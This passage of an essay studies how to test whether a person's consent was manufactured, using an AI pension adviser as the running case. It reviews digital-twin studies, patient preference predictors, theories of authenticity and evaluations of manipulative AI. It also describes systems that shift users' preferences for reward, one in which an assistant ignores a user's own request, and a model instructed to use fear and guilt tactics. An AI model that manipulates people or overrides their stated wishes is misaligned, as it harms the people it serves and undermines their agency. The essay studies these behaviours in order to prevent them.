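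Researchers can't directly test a digital twin's prediction of what a customer would have agreed to under another condition, because they see each customer in only one. They can still test whether twins reproduce the average effect of an influence, and whether the twins predict differences among people in the same condition.

Digital twins can reproduce an experiment's effect on a group yet fail to predict individuals' answers. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) compared people with their twins in 12 classic experiments. In the framing experiment, the wording moved the twins' answers by 0.94 standard deviations and the people's by 0.76, a reasonable match. But among those who saw the same frame, the correlation between people's answers and their twins' was 0.003, so a twin's answer was useless for predicting that person's answer. Across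 the experiments, the median correlation was 0.028.

Sometimes the twins' average answers were wrong too. An irrelevant number shifted people's estimates by 0.93 standard deviations but their twins' by only 0.12. Past spending affected the twins' decisions in the opposite direction from people's. These twins ran on a small, older model. In a further test on political attitudes, newer models improved some results, but not reliably enough for researchers to survey fewer real people.

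Simulations have also misjudged the effect of defaults. *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (2026) describes an analysis of two experiments that compared opt-in with opt-out choices about organ donation and green energy. Each of about 600 people per experiment saw one version, and a model predicted each person's answer under both. The resulting estimates of the default effect were substantially biased. Peng and colleagues' twins showed a strong default effect in a well-known experiment but none in a newly designed one, where real people did show it. Descriptions of the well-known experiment were probably in the models' training data. A twin of Ruth might therefore respond to pressure as textbooks describe rather than as she would.

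The tests of consent depend above all on how a person yields to influence. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, examined this by comparing simulated users with 50 people from an earlier experiment, who read the beginning of an AI's answer and decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up. The topic and the AI's apparent certainty varied. The best simulated users in the main comparison were off from the human rates of reliance by an average of 22.5 percentage points. They were off by 8.3 points on the differences between topics, while assuming no differences would have been off by only 4.6. Repeating the experiment with new people would be expected to be off by about 3.5.

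Wang and Hu simulated generic users, not particular people, used only open models, and had only the group results from the original experiment. A well-informed twin might do better, but showing that would require testing it on reliance, because accuracy on survey questions wouldn't establish it.

Models are also poor at judging which arguments change people's minds. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark any reply that changes it. The researchers paired 3,016 successful replies with unsuccessful ones and asked eight models, playing the original poster, to judge each reply separately. The models were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They also gave emotional appeals less weight than people did.

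That error would matter for Ruth because her adviser relied on her dread of being a burden. If her twin is less moved by that dread than she is, it may give the same answer with and without the talk about her daughter. The tester would then wrongly conclude that the talk had made no difference.

### Predicting what an unconscious patient would choose

The most developed proposal for using a twin in consent concerns patients who can't be asked. Doctors usually expect relatives to decide as the patient would have, which means answering what Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp (2026) call the "counterfactual question" in *Paediatric Preference Prediction*. Wilkinson and colleagues cite a review in which relatives misidentified patients' wishes about end-of-life care in a third or more of cases.

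Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed predicting a patient's choice from surveys of demographically similar people. Critics objected that this ignores the patient's own reasons. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues therefore proposed fine-tuning a model on material from the patient, such as emails, medical records and answers to questions about treatment. The model would predict which treatment the patient would want, how certain they would be, and how much say they would want their family to have.

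Earp and colleagues describe S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state whose husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. Most women like her might refuse it, but her own writing might suggest she would accept. Enoch's distinction helps explain the appeal of using her writing to predict her choice. S can't exercise sovereignty now, but her doctors can still try to treat her in line with her own commitments.

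Marchegiani (2026) argues against the predictor in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*. If S's messages show what she would want, her relatives should read the messages themselves, with the dates and context that fine-tuning strips away. If they don't, the model fills the gap with patterns from other people, but its output still appears to represent S's own wishes. Marchegiani would instead use AI to find relevant passages and show them to the relatives word for word, sorted into those for and against the treatment.

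This is a strong argument when S has written something clear. But her writing may be only indirect evidence. Perhaps she never mentioned feeding tubes, but wrote for years about her fear of dependence and her religious objections to hastening death. Somebody has to weigh those passages against each other, and a model might do that better than a grieving husband. Nobody has shown that it would, and the evidence on people's reactions to particular questions suggests it would be difficult.

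In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) respond to this kind of technical doubt and to objections about privacy, cost and damage to family relationships. They cite a prototype that predicted preferences with up to 70.6% accuracy, which its developers consider at least as good as typical estimates for relatives. Two of Earp and colleagues' critics were on the team that built it. Earp and colleagues also cite a score of about 85% for interview-based twins, but that figure is a twin's score divided by people's own consistency, and predicting the most common answer for everyone also scores well on this measure. The prototype should also have to beat that simple rule before anyone concludes that its predictions reflect the individual patient.

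Earp and colleagues concede that no one can fully validate a prediction about an incapacitated person. There may be no record of what the patient wanted, and the patient may die. Even patients who recover may have changed, so their later answers may not match what they would have said before. They propose comparing the accuracy of predictors and relatives on hypothetical choices made by people who still have capacity. This is a fair way to choose between two imperfect methods, since relatives' guesses can't be fully validated either, but it doesn't justify using either method when the patient can answer.

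A related proposal, the "digital life model", would simulate how someone's values might change, and so how they might later judge a decision. Wilkinson and colleagues consider extending preference prediction to children such as Hannah, a 12-year-old who refused a heart transplant. The real girl behind the case later changed her mind, and at 18 she was glad she had. They warn that such predictions could be self-reinforcing. If Ruth's adviser told her that a simulation of her older self was delighted with the arrangement, hearing this might help make her delighted with it.

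### Simulating what people call consent

Researchers can also use simulation to study how the public judges consent. In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) used language models to repeat three studies of ordinary people's legal judgments, including one on the kind of deception that Sommers studied. Each session starts with no memory of the others, so Arbel could treat sessions as separate participants and randomly assign them to different versions of a story.

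In the models' answers, as in people's, a lie about what a transaction essentially is undermined consent more than a lie about some other fact that matters to the person. Arbel found that the models were better at identifying which facts matter to people than at estimating how much each one matters. Such simulations could help a regulator draft a survey about consent, but like Sommers's surveys, they can't settle whether anyone's consent is authentic.

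### Asking the twin instead of the person

Even a perfect prediction that a person would agree is not that person's permission. If Ruth's firm moved her savings because her simulated twin had agreed, it would have taken the final decision away from her.

*Cognitive Digital Twins* (Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues, 2026) warns that simulations of people could replace their participation and consent. In its example, a clinic tries out treatment changes on a digital twin of Diego, who has depression. Diego says involving his family would harm him, but the twin's output suggests it would help. Diego could be wrong, but twins currently predict individual reactions so poorly that the disagreement is mainly a reason to doubt the twin. Even disagreement with a much better twin should only prompt his therapist to ask him more questions.

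The other danger is that a twin good enough to audit Ruth's consent could also help a firm obtain it. An auditor would look for fair descriptions of the arrangement that lead the twin to refuse, and a salesman could use the same results to avoid those descriptions. Market researchers already test material on twins. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) describes twins that respond to advertising claims, mailers and commercials. Testing a leaflet isn't sinister, but Bonagiri and colleagues list vulnerability to persuasion among the traits a twin might model.

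Selling also requires much less accuracy than auditing. Suppose each of 100,000 customers would sign after hearing one of two pitches but not the other. A firm that chose pitches at random would get about 50,000 signatures, and a firm whose twins picked the right pitch 55% of the time would get about 55,000. The extra 5,000 could be very profitable, but the same twins would be almost useless for finding out whether Ruth's own agreement depended on the pitch.

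Bonagiri and colleagues propose stronger rules for high-risk twins, including consent, limits on their purpose, independent review and a way for people to contest what a twin implies about them. A rule against passing an auditor's twin to a sales department would be sensible but not enough, because Kinzinger and Hartmann's results suggest that a firm could build its own twin from records it already holds.

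### Uses that tolerate the errors

Current twins aren't accurate enough to certify or void Ruth's consent. They aren't even reliable enough for choosing which customers a tester should interview, because a customer whose twin gives the same answer under every wording may be just as susceptible to the wording as anyone else.

Simulated twins could help prepare questions for real people. A regulator drawing up a list of frames could try hundreds of descriptions on twins and test the most promising ones on customers. Testing on twins might miss an important frame, so the regulator should add others from experts and earlier experiments. Measuring average effects would still require a randomized trial with real customers.

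Earp and colleagues credit two commentators on their proposal with another use for the predictor, which is to draft an advance directive while the person can still correct it. A twin built from Ruth's old letters could be used the same way. Before she signed, it might predict that she would refuse to let anyone move her money without asking her. A tester could then show her the prediction and the letters behind it, and ask whether she still feels that way. If the prediction was wrong, she could say so.

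## Error rates and how much a passed test shows

Every test so far can pass manufactured consent and fail authentic consent, and nobody has measured how often. The closest figure is from the warden experiment, where about 30% of people still did what the manipulative adviser wanted, though some of them may have wanted it anyway. The numbers below are therefore invented, but they show how much a passed test should change a tester's mind.

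Suppose that 1,000 people have signed up with Ruth's adviser, and that half of these agreements are manufactured. A tester uses a test that 30% of manufactured agreements and 80% of authentic ones pass. That makes 150 manufactured and 400 authentic passes, so about 27% of the agreements that pass are manufactured. In general, if *m* is the share of all agreements that are manufactured, *f* the share of those that pass, and *p* the share of authentic agreements that pass, then

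chance of manufacture after a pass = *mf* / (*mf* + (1 − *m*)*p*).

The chance that Ruth's agreement was manufactured even though it passed the test depends heavily on what share of agreements the adviser manufactures. The chance is 4% if the adviser manufactures one agreement in ten, and 77% if it manufactures nine in ten.

| Result (invented figures) | Manufactured agreements that pass, of 500 | Authentic agreements that pass, of 500 | Chance that a passed agreement is manufactured |
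|---|---|---|---|
| One test passed | 150 | 400 | 27% |
| Two independent tests passed | 45 | 320 | 12% |
| Two tests passed that err on the same cases | 150 | 400 | 27% |
| One test passed after the persuader has learned to beat it 75% of the time | 375 | 400 | 48% |

### One persuader behind every answer

Two tests are independent in this sense if a manufactured agreement that passes the first is no more likely than other manufactured agreements to pass the second, and the same holds for authentic ones. Independence is doubtful when one persuader has shaped all the answers. If the adviser made Ruth's dread of being a burden strong enough, that dread alone could make her pass three tests, by signing under every wording, signing again a week later and ignoring a rival's figures.

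Tests can also partly overlap. Suppose 60% of the manufactured agreements that pass the first test also pass the second, instead of 30%, while authentic ones still pass at 80%. An agreement that passes both tests then has a 22% chance of being manufactured, which is closer to the result for one test than to the 12% for two independent tests.

Researchers could measure the overlap by manipulating volunteers and checking whether those who pass one test tend to pass the other. Comparing results among ordinary customers wouldn't be enough, because two good tests should often give the same result by detecting the same manufactured agreements. A tester can also look for evidence that doesn't come from Ruth's answers, such as facts the adviser knew and left out.

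A firm can learn to beat a test without meaning to. If a regulator counts how many customers sign again after a week, and the firm keeps whichever version of its adviser does best, the firm may end up with the version whose pressure lasts longest. In the invented example, passing a second, independent test that the firm hasn't adapted to would lower the chance that consent was manufactured from 48% to 26%. If the firm had also learned to beat the second test 75% of the time, the chance after passing both would still be 47%.

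### Could the adviser have sold her the opposite?

The reversal test checks whether the same adviser could have won the person's agreement to the opposite. In Ruth's case, the adviser would have spent the hour persuading her to leave her money alone and turn down any offer to manage it. The adviser could have used her dread for this too, by telling her that her daughter would have to support her if someone else lost her savings.

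If the adviser could have succeeded either way, Ruth's signature shows what the adviser wanted and very little about what she values. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the arrangement suits half of all customers, and that the adviser signs up 90% of those it suits and 80% of those it doesn't. A signature then raises the chance that the arrangement suits the customer from 50% to only 53%. If a less persuasive adviser signs up 70% and 20% of the same two groups, a signature raises that chance to 78%. The more persuasive adviser collects more signatures, but each is weaker evidence that the arrangement suits the customer.

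A yes on the reversal test doesn't prove that consent was manufactured. Someone with no settled view might accept a good, honest case for either side, and a patient might follow whatever her doctor recommends because she has sensibly decided to trust him. A no doesn't prove that consent is authentic either, because some fears push people in only one direction.

An experimenter could measure reversibility by randomly assigning comparable customers to two groups, with the same adviser arguing for delegating in the first and against it in the second. No signature would take effect until everyone had learned about the experiment. If 80 of 100 people signed in the first group and 30 of 100 in the second, we would estimate that at least 50 of the first group's 80 signatures depended on which side the adviser took.

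Rahman and colleagues' experiment on COVID-19 claims was close to a reversal test, because the single adviser was randomly assigned which answer to defend. The adviser changed many people's minds whether it argued for the true answer or the false one. If half of its attempts had been to correct a mistake and half to cause one, only about 60% of the changes would have been to the right answer. The experiment tested beliefs about facts, and nobody seems to have run a similar one on consent. Such an experiment would also describe a group rather than Ruth herself, because she would still remember the first hour when she heard an hour of argument for the other side.

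### Same values, different pasts

A deeper objection to most of these tests is that they examine how a person is disposed to answer now, but whether somebody manufactured her agreement depends on how she acquired that disposition.

*The Threat from Manipulation Arguments* (Matheson, 2018) quotes a later retelling of the philosopher Alfred Mele's well-known example about two colleagues. Ann is a philosopher who works tirelessly. Beth is just as talented but enjoys other things more, and works only as much as she must. Their dean wants more work from Beth, so psychologists identify the values that drive Ann, and neuroscientists implant them in Beth and erase any of Beth's values that compete with them. Beth now works as hard as Ann, and on reflection each fully supports her own way of life.

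Suppose the dean then asks both women to teach an extra course, and both agree. Each would still agree however the job was described, after a month's thought, and after hearing a union representative argue against it, and each would be glad about it in five years. Both women pass the same tests, although the dean manufactured only Beth's agreement.

Christman's test is whether people would feel alienated from a desire if they learned their history. Weimer (2009) points out in *Beyond History* that their reaction would depend on the mind they have now, which is a problem for the test. Even if Beth were told about her brainwashing, she would judge it by Ann's values and might be grateful for it.

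The objection doesn't defeat every test. A but-for test separates Beth from Ann, because Beth would presumably have refused the extra course if the neuroscientists hadn't intervened. A reflection test that starts with the person as she was before the influence also separates them. But both tests can also fail someone whose values changed for good reasons, so the tester still needs to know which kinds of history are harmful.

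As Weimer explains it, Mele's answer is roughly that a value isn't authentically a person's own if she acquired it in a way that bypassed her capacities for controlling her mental life, such as her ability to assess and revise her values, and as a result she is practically unable to get rid of it. Beth seems to meet both conditions. Ruth probably doesn't meet the second, since she could get over a dread that an adviser took only an hour to stir up. But her signature could bind her before she got over it, so bypassing alone may be enough to make an agreement inauthentic.

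A good history isn't enough either. In another of Mele's examples, an addiction specialist deliberately makes herself addicted to heroin to study the experience. She later decides the experiment is too dangerous but can't rid herself of the desire, so she no longer has it autonomously, even though she developed it autonomously. A standing authorisation could also stop being autonomous if Ruth gave it freely and later found she couldn't withdraw it.

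Some philosophers deny that history matters. De Marco and Cyr's *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* quotes Harry Frankfurt's view that how autonomous a choice is doesn't depend on the origin of the conditions that led to it. Talbert's *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame* (2009) defends a similar position about blame. He argues that if manipulators turned Beth into a psychological duplicate of the murderer Charles Manson and she then maliciously injured someone, it would be reasonable to blame her, because she would be acting from ill will, wherever it came from.

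Talbert may be right about blame, but his argument doesn't apply to consent. Beth's victims are responding to her attitude toward them, which they did nothing to produce. But the dean would be claiming permission from someone whose values the dean had rewritten to get it. We can therefore hold Beth responsible for how she treats other people without letting the dean rely on her consent.

It also matters who or what changed Beth. De Marco and Cyr describe a woman whose values change overnight because of an electromagnetic storm. If a storm had changed Beth, the dean wouldn't have manufactured her agreement just by asking, though we might still doubt that it was authentic. De Marco and Cyr also mention that some new parents and religious converts report radical changes they didn't foresee or control, and we don't usually dismiss what such people agree to afterwards.

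### How a preference was formed

Everyone's values have outside causes, so a historical test has to separate harmful causes from harmless ones. Enoch thinks this requires a moral judgment. He describes a woman in a patriarchal society who goes hungry so that the men in her family can eat more, and wholeheartedly endorses doing so. Her endorsement may only show how deep the oppression goes. The content of her preference isn't decisive either, since a woman under no such pressure might make the same sacrifice out of love. Enoch holds that the first woman's preference isn't autonomous because a social order that violates her rights helped to cause it. If he is right, we have to decide what an adviser owes its customers before we can decide whether it manufactured Ruth's agreement.

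On the Blog of the APA, Pettigrew argues that some preferences formed under unjust pressure can still support consent, depending on the mechanism that formed them. In one of his examples, a person whose family punished them whenever they wanted anything for themselves became sincerely generous to protect themselves, and now offers a guest an ornament. In another, a person agrees to risky surgery because their whole society taught them that only a life of productive work has value.

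Both preferences are genuine, and generosity is usually admirable, but Pettigrew thinks neither preference supports fully effective consent. The threat of punishment left the generous person little room to decide what to value. The patient may have had that room but lacked access to other ways of thinking. Holt, the reluctant parent, had more room and more access, and Pettigrew thinks the love of parenting that Holt developed by raising a child does support fully effective consent.

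A tester can therefore check the transcript for how much of the hour the adviser spent on the arrangement itself, such as what a year of transfers might look like, and how much it spent on Ruth's daughter. The tester can also check whether it ever mentioned why a sensible person might refuse. An hour of conversation leaves most of a person's other ideas intact, so Ruth's agreement is probably less compromised than the patient's.

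Pettigrew also treats the wrong as a matter of degree. The guest does wrong by taking the ornament, but extorting it would have been worse. If manufacture comes in degrees too, the invented calculation was too simple, because its error rates depend on where somebody draws the line between manufactured and authentic consent.

### Whether anyone can detect authenticity

Even a correct theory of authenticity would be useless for testing if nobody could apply it, and Ahlin (2017) argues in *The impossibility of reliably determining the authenticity of desires* that nobody can. He imagines Anna, a ballet dancer who loves dancing more than anything. She has injured her leg and refuses minor surgery, although without it she risks an amputation that would end her career. She has capacity, understands the facts and is under no pressure. Her doctor thinks the refusal is out of character and wonders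 whether it is authentic.

Under one family of theories, Anna's desire is authentic if she would endorse it after learning exactly why she has it. Her doctor can't observe a hypothetical endorsement. If Anna tried to gain that self-knowledge, the doctor would need to confirm that she had succeeded and that her endorsement was real. Ahlin thinks this would take brain imaging and psychological knowledge that don't exist.

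On other theories, whether the desire is authentic depends on where it came from. The doctor would then have to work out when it formed and whether Anna controlled the process. That might involve investigating her life and interviewing people who knew her at the time, which would also require her consent.

Under a third group of theories, a desire's authenticity depends on whether it fits with the person's other desires. Nobody can list all of a person's desires, and a conflict between two desires doesn't show which one is inauthentic. If a woman surprises everyone who knows her by saying she is gay, their surprise is no reason to think her new openness is inauthentic. Anna's devotion to ballet might likewise be less authentic than her refusal. Ahlin concludes that authenticity shouldn't be a condition of informed consent, though he allows that his classification may have missed a workable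 theory.

Part of the answer is that Ahlin sets a high standard, because he is asking whether a doctor could use authenticity to override a patient. A test that 30% of manufactured agreements pass is far too unreliable for that, but it may still justify asking Ruth to decide again. Ahlin accepts that a surprising decision may oblige a doctor to check that the patient understands her situation.

His argument is harder to answer when it comes to measuring error rates, because that requires agreements whose authenticity we already know. Experimenters can know which people they tried to manipulate, but not which of them would have agreed without the manipulation. They can estimate how many agreements in a group the manipulation produced, but that doesn't show which ones.

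The same philosopher, now publishing as Ahlin Marceta, later offered a partial solution. *A non-ideal authenticity-based conceptualization of personal autonomy* (Ahlin Marceta, 2018) argues that inauthenticity is easier to detect than authenticity. It requires two signs together. The desire must depart from how the person usually thinks and behaves, and it must have a cause that is alien to them. In a real case, a 40-year-old man suddenly developed a sexual interest in children, which disappeared when surgeons removed a brain tumour and returned when the tumour grew back. Anna's refusal shows only the first sign, because nobody knows what caused it, so her doctor isn't justified in calling it inauthentic.

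The two signs can mislead even when both are present. A quiet 90-year-old woman began telling jokes and flirting with young men because of untreated syphilis, and she enjoyed her new self and didn't want to lose it. Ahlin Marceta therefore limits his proposal to people whose medical condition may lead them to decide in ways that hurt themselves or others. Ruth has no such condition, so the proposal doesn't cover her. But a tester could still use the two signs, treating her old rule about keeping an eye on her money as evidence of how she usually thinks and the transcript as evidence of an outside cause.

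In *The need for authenticity-based autonomy in medical ethics*, White (2018) gives a reason not to abandon authenticity altogether: she thinks it protects patients whose choices other people merely disagree with, especially when the stakes are high. A Jehovah's Witness's refusal of blood may look irrational to her doctor, but evidence that it fits her lifelong commitments is a good reply. This supports using authenticity to defend an unusual decision, which is safer than requiring everyone to prove that their decisions are authentic.

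### Hesitant people who mean it

In the invented example, 450 of the 1,000 agreements fail the test, and 100 of those (22%) are authentic. Requiring more passes makes this error more common. If a tester used six independent tests with the same rates and required an agreement to pass all of them, only about 26% of authentic agreements would pass.

The people who wrongly fail are unlikely to be a random sample. Suppose that two thirds of authentic agreements are firm and one third are hesitant, and that 95% of the firm ones pass but only half of the hesitant ones do. The overall pass rate is then 80%, but about 83% of the authentic agreements that fail come from hesitant people. A skilled persuader can also leave people feeling certain, so a tester who treats doubt as a warning sign may favour the agreements that need the most scrutiny.

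*Communications Between Volunteers and Health Researchers during Recruitment and Informed Consent* describes a real volunteer, Rain, who was in "two minds" about taking part. He lived in a rural area, was in daily pain, and had contacted the research project mainly because he hoped for a quick referral to a specialist. He asked what difficult issues an interview might raise, and said it might help the researcher but he would still be suffering. He later gave the interview.

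If the invitation had stressed that the study offered no treatment, Rain might have refused, and so failed a robustness test. He may also have kept hoping for the referral, which would be a reason to check what he expected. But he himself raised doubts about the actual terms of the study before he took part. Those doubts are better evidence that he was using his own judgment than an immediate, cheerful yes would have been.

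## Building the tests into an AI system

A tester examines Ruth's signature only after the AI has advised her. The AI's developers could act earlier by measuring its influence on people before release, changing what its training rewards, or giving it written principles to follow.

### Measuring manipulation before release

Google DeepMind tested its Gemini 3 Pro model on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* describes the nine experiments, which covered public policy, finance and health.

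The finance task was much like Ruth's decision. Participants divided an imaginary sum, such as £1,000, between a stable fund and a risky one. They then discussed the choice with the model for at least five exchanges and divided the money again. The model had a hidden instruction to promote one of the funds. It also had instructions to use manipulative tactics with one group, and not to deceive people or invent facts with another. A control group read six cards that favoured one fund. Afterwards, participants could ask to see a professional adviser and stake a small bonus on their chosen mix.

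The researchers measured how often the model tried to manipulate people separately from how much people's beliefs and behaviour changed. To detect attempts at manipulation, they had an AI judge look for eight cues, including appeals to fear or guilt and false urgency. They used the judge only on the policy conversations because they had checked its accuracy only on that subject. They compared the changes in belief and behaviour with those of people who had read the cards.

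When told to manipulate, the model used at least one cue in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% otherwise. But on policy, both versions changed more minds than the cards did, with no detectable difference between them. In finance, both versions also beat the cards, and the manipulative version did better than the other only at strengthening views people already leaned towards. In health, only the manipulative version reversed more opinions than the cards did.

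Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with smaller changes in people's views, while maligning others was correlated with larger ones. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear when people were already resisting. Still, counting how often Ruth's adviser mentioned her daughter would show how it treats customers, but not how many signatures the tactic produced.

The evaluation most closely resembles a but-for test applied to a group. However, the control group read one-sided material, so the comparison measures what a conversation adds to a biased leaflet rather than to fair information. The finance task could also be the basis for a reversal test, because the model promoted the stable fund to some people and the risky one to others. The researchers explained the experiment to participants at the end, so they could have added a disclosure test with little extra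 work by asking participants to divide the money again.

The evaluation doesn't require significant harm, as the AI Act's ban does, and researchers couldn't ethically cause such harm. But its results may not carry over to Ruth's adviser. Participants in India differed from those in Britain or America in 22 of 24 comparisons, and success in one subject area didn't predict success in another. Ruth's firm would have to test its own version, with its own instructions, on people like its customers.

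### Penalising changes in what people want

A firm could use its test results as a training reward, but the adviser might then learn to pass the test while still manufacturing consent. The firm could instead make sure that training doesn't reward the adviser for changing what people want.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried building such tests into recommenders, the software that chooses which items to show people online. A recommender trained to keep users engaged over a long period can do better by shifting their preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy. The researchers propose a four-step remedy.

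1. Use records of what people saw and chose to train a model that predicts how their preferences change.
2. Simulate how those preferences would develop under a new recommender, and under one that picks items at random.
3. Judge the items people choose under the new recommender by their current preferences, their initial preferences and the preferences they would have had under the random one.
4. Train the new recommender to maximise a weighted sum of the three scores.

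If *r* is how much a person with given preferences would value the chosen items, and *v*₁ and *v*₂ are weights, the recommender maximises the expected value of

*r*(current) + *v*₁*r*(initial) + *v*₂*r*(random).

Suppose Ruth's adviser can spend an hour stirring up her dread until she values delegating at 9. She valued it at 3 beforehand, and would have valued it at 4 after an hour of randomly chosen remarks about pensions. With equal weights, the three values add up to 16. Suppose the adviser could instead find her a cheaper fund to watch over herself, which she would value at 6 in all three cases, for a total of 18. Training on current preferences alone favours stirring up the dread (9 against 6), while the penalised version favours the cheaper fund (18 against 16).

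Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences the researchers knew. The table gives the average total scores for recommenders trained to look ahead.

| Preferences used to judge the items | Ordinary training | Penalised training |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Under a random recommender | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The penalised recommender lost about 30% of its engagement, but its choices suited the simulated users' initial preferences far better. Training it on predicted preferences instead of true ones gave similar results. The researchers had designed these users so that a recommender would benefit from shifting their preferences, so the experiment shows that the penalty can work but doesn't show how real recommenders behave. With real people, the penalty would depend on predicting what each person would otherwise have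 wanted, which digital twins do badly.

The penalty also depends on the baseline. Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would compare people's preferences with those they would develop if they knew about all the available content and controlled their own development. That resembles a reflection test. Nobody can observe such people, so the baseline is the random recommender instead, which makes the comparison a but-for test. But random selection isn't neutral, since an adviser that picked subjects at random might spend twenty minutes telling Ruth about pension fraud.

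Initial preferences are a poor baseline when people learn something. If a fair comparison of charges led Ruth to value switching at 9 instead of 3, the penalty would treat that change the same way as the dread. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalise some harmless changes.

### Choosing which version of a person to satisfy

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses the problem more generally. Training usually assumes that one fixed reward function represents what a person wants. In the paper's model, an AI system's actions can change both the world and the person's reward function.

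In their main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob doesn't want to see them, and the first exposure scores −100. But that exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values each further one at 100. Over three rounds, a system that adds up Bob's reactions as they happen gets −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, compared with zero for leaving him alone. It therefore converts him, even though he objected at the start.

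Using only Bob's initial preferences avoids this, but if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system will show him conspiracy theories forever. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. A therapy chatbot trained on a patient's initial preferences might encourage unhealthy thinking that the patient later comes to question.

Satisfying a person's final preferences has the same weakness as relying on their later endorsement. In another example, Alice asks an assistant to refuse her any unhealthy food. The assistant learns that soothing her worries about her health will satisfy her more than nagging her, so it ignores her request. Alice ends up happy with a diet that would have horrified her at the start.

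Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable action. They doubt that any formula could solve this problem, because the same numbers can describe very different cases. Bob's figures, for example, could also describe a man who hates exercise until someone gets him to start. So someone has to decide which changes are legitimate before choosing whose preferences count.

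### Removing the incentive to work through a fear

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, don't try to score changes in people's preferences. They try to train a system that gains nothing by causing them. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what would be good for it and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. Ruth's dread seems to qualify. What the adviser says can affect her signature by two routes:

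adviser's words → what Ruth knows about the funds → signature

adviser's words → Ruth's dread → signature

A system has an incentive to control the dread only if there is a path from its action through the dread to its reward. The environment contains such a path, so Farquhar and colleagues remove it from the calculation used in training. For each possible action *a*, they calculate

score of *a* = *U*(*a*, *Z*(*ā*)),

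where *U* is the reward and *Z*(*ā*) is the delicate state that would have followed from a default action *ā*.

Suppose the default is to answer Ruth's questions plainly, which gives her a 40% chance of signing. Mentioning her daughter raises this to 70%, entirely by increasing her dread. Showing her a table of charges raises it to 50%, entirely by informing her. Ordinary training to obtain signatures favours mentioning the daughter. The path-specific objective holds her dread at its default level, so mentioning the daughter scores 40% and the table scores 50%.

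An adviser trained this way might still frighten Ruth by accident, and would have no incentive to calm an unfounded fear. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend the method only where the delicate state is stable, that is, where unintended side effects are unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because many different sources influence people. A worried pensioner has less of this protection during an hour alone with an adviser.

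The method also needs a causal model of the person, because experiments alone can't identify these effects beyond a single step. Someone has to choose the default, as the judges in *Montgomery* had to decide what conversation to imagine. If the firm chose its old sales script, the baseline would include whatever dread that script produces. Designers must also decide what counts as delicate, which is hard when a remark about Ruth's daughter both informs and frightens her.

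### Extrapolating what everyone would want

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed the most ambitious version of the reflection test in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He suggested that a superintelligent AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be. It would then act where those extrapolated wishes agree.

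Extrapolating a person's wishes is attractive in simple cases. If a man asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, and the diamond is in box B, handing him box B gives him what he really wants. But the further the extrapolation goes, the harder it is for the actual person to recognise the result as their own wish, and Yudkowsky saw this as a danger.

Acting only on agreement partly deals with the problem of multiple informed selves. If Ruth's answer depended on the order in which she learned the facts, the AI wouldn't treat either answer as her wish. But like other reflection tests, the extrapolation could inherit values that persuaders had already changed, and nobody knows how to carry it out. Yudkowsky was asking what a very powerful AI should do for humanity as a whole, not how to obtain one person's permission. Still, acting on Ruth's extrapolated wishes without asking her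 would take away her sovereignty.

### Written principles

OpenAI rejects that kind of substitution in the October 2026 version of its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that, under the Spec, a model shouldn't privately decide what someone "really" wants. The model may help users reflect, for instance when they might regret sending an angry email. But it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made". An adviser following this rule could remind Ruth that she likes to keep an eye on her money, but it couldn't count her predicted agreement as a signature.

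OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists human agency as one of five core values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Developers may still ask the model to take a particular perspective, so Ruth's firm could presumably tell its adviser to argue for delegating, within OpenAI's limits.

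*Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, January 2026) comes close to two of the tests. It accepts a person's reliance on Claude, Anthropic's model, if the person would endorse that reliance on reflection, which is a reflection test. It also says that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. This resembles the disclosure test, but depends on the influencer's reaction instead of the person's. A model that was comfortable disclosing its use of Ruth's dread would pass, even if she would be angry to learn of it.

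Outsiders would struggle to check compliance with either principle. Anthropic accepts that preferring judgment to strict rules comes "at some expense of predictability, transparency, and evaluability", and thinks clear rules make most sense when mistakes would do serious harm. A clear rule seems suitable for lasting control over someone's pension. If the rule forbade requesting an authorisation after the thirtieth minute, an auditor could check compliance by reading the transcript, but couldn't learn from it what Ruth would endorse on reflection.

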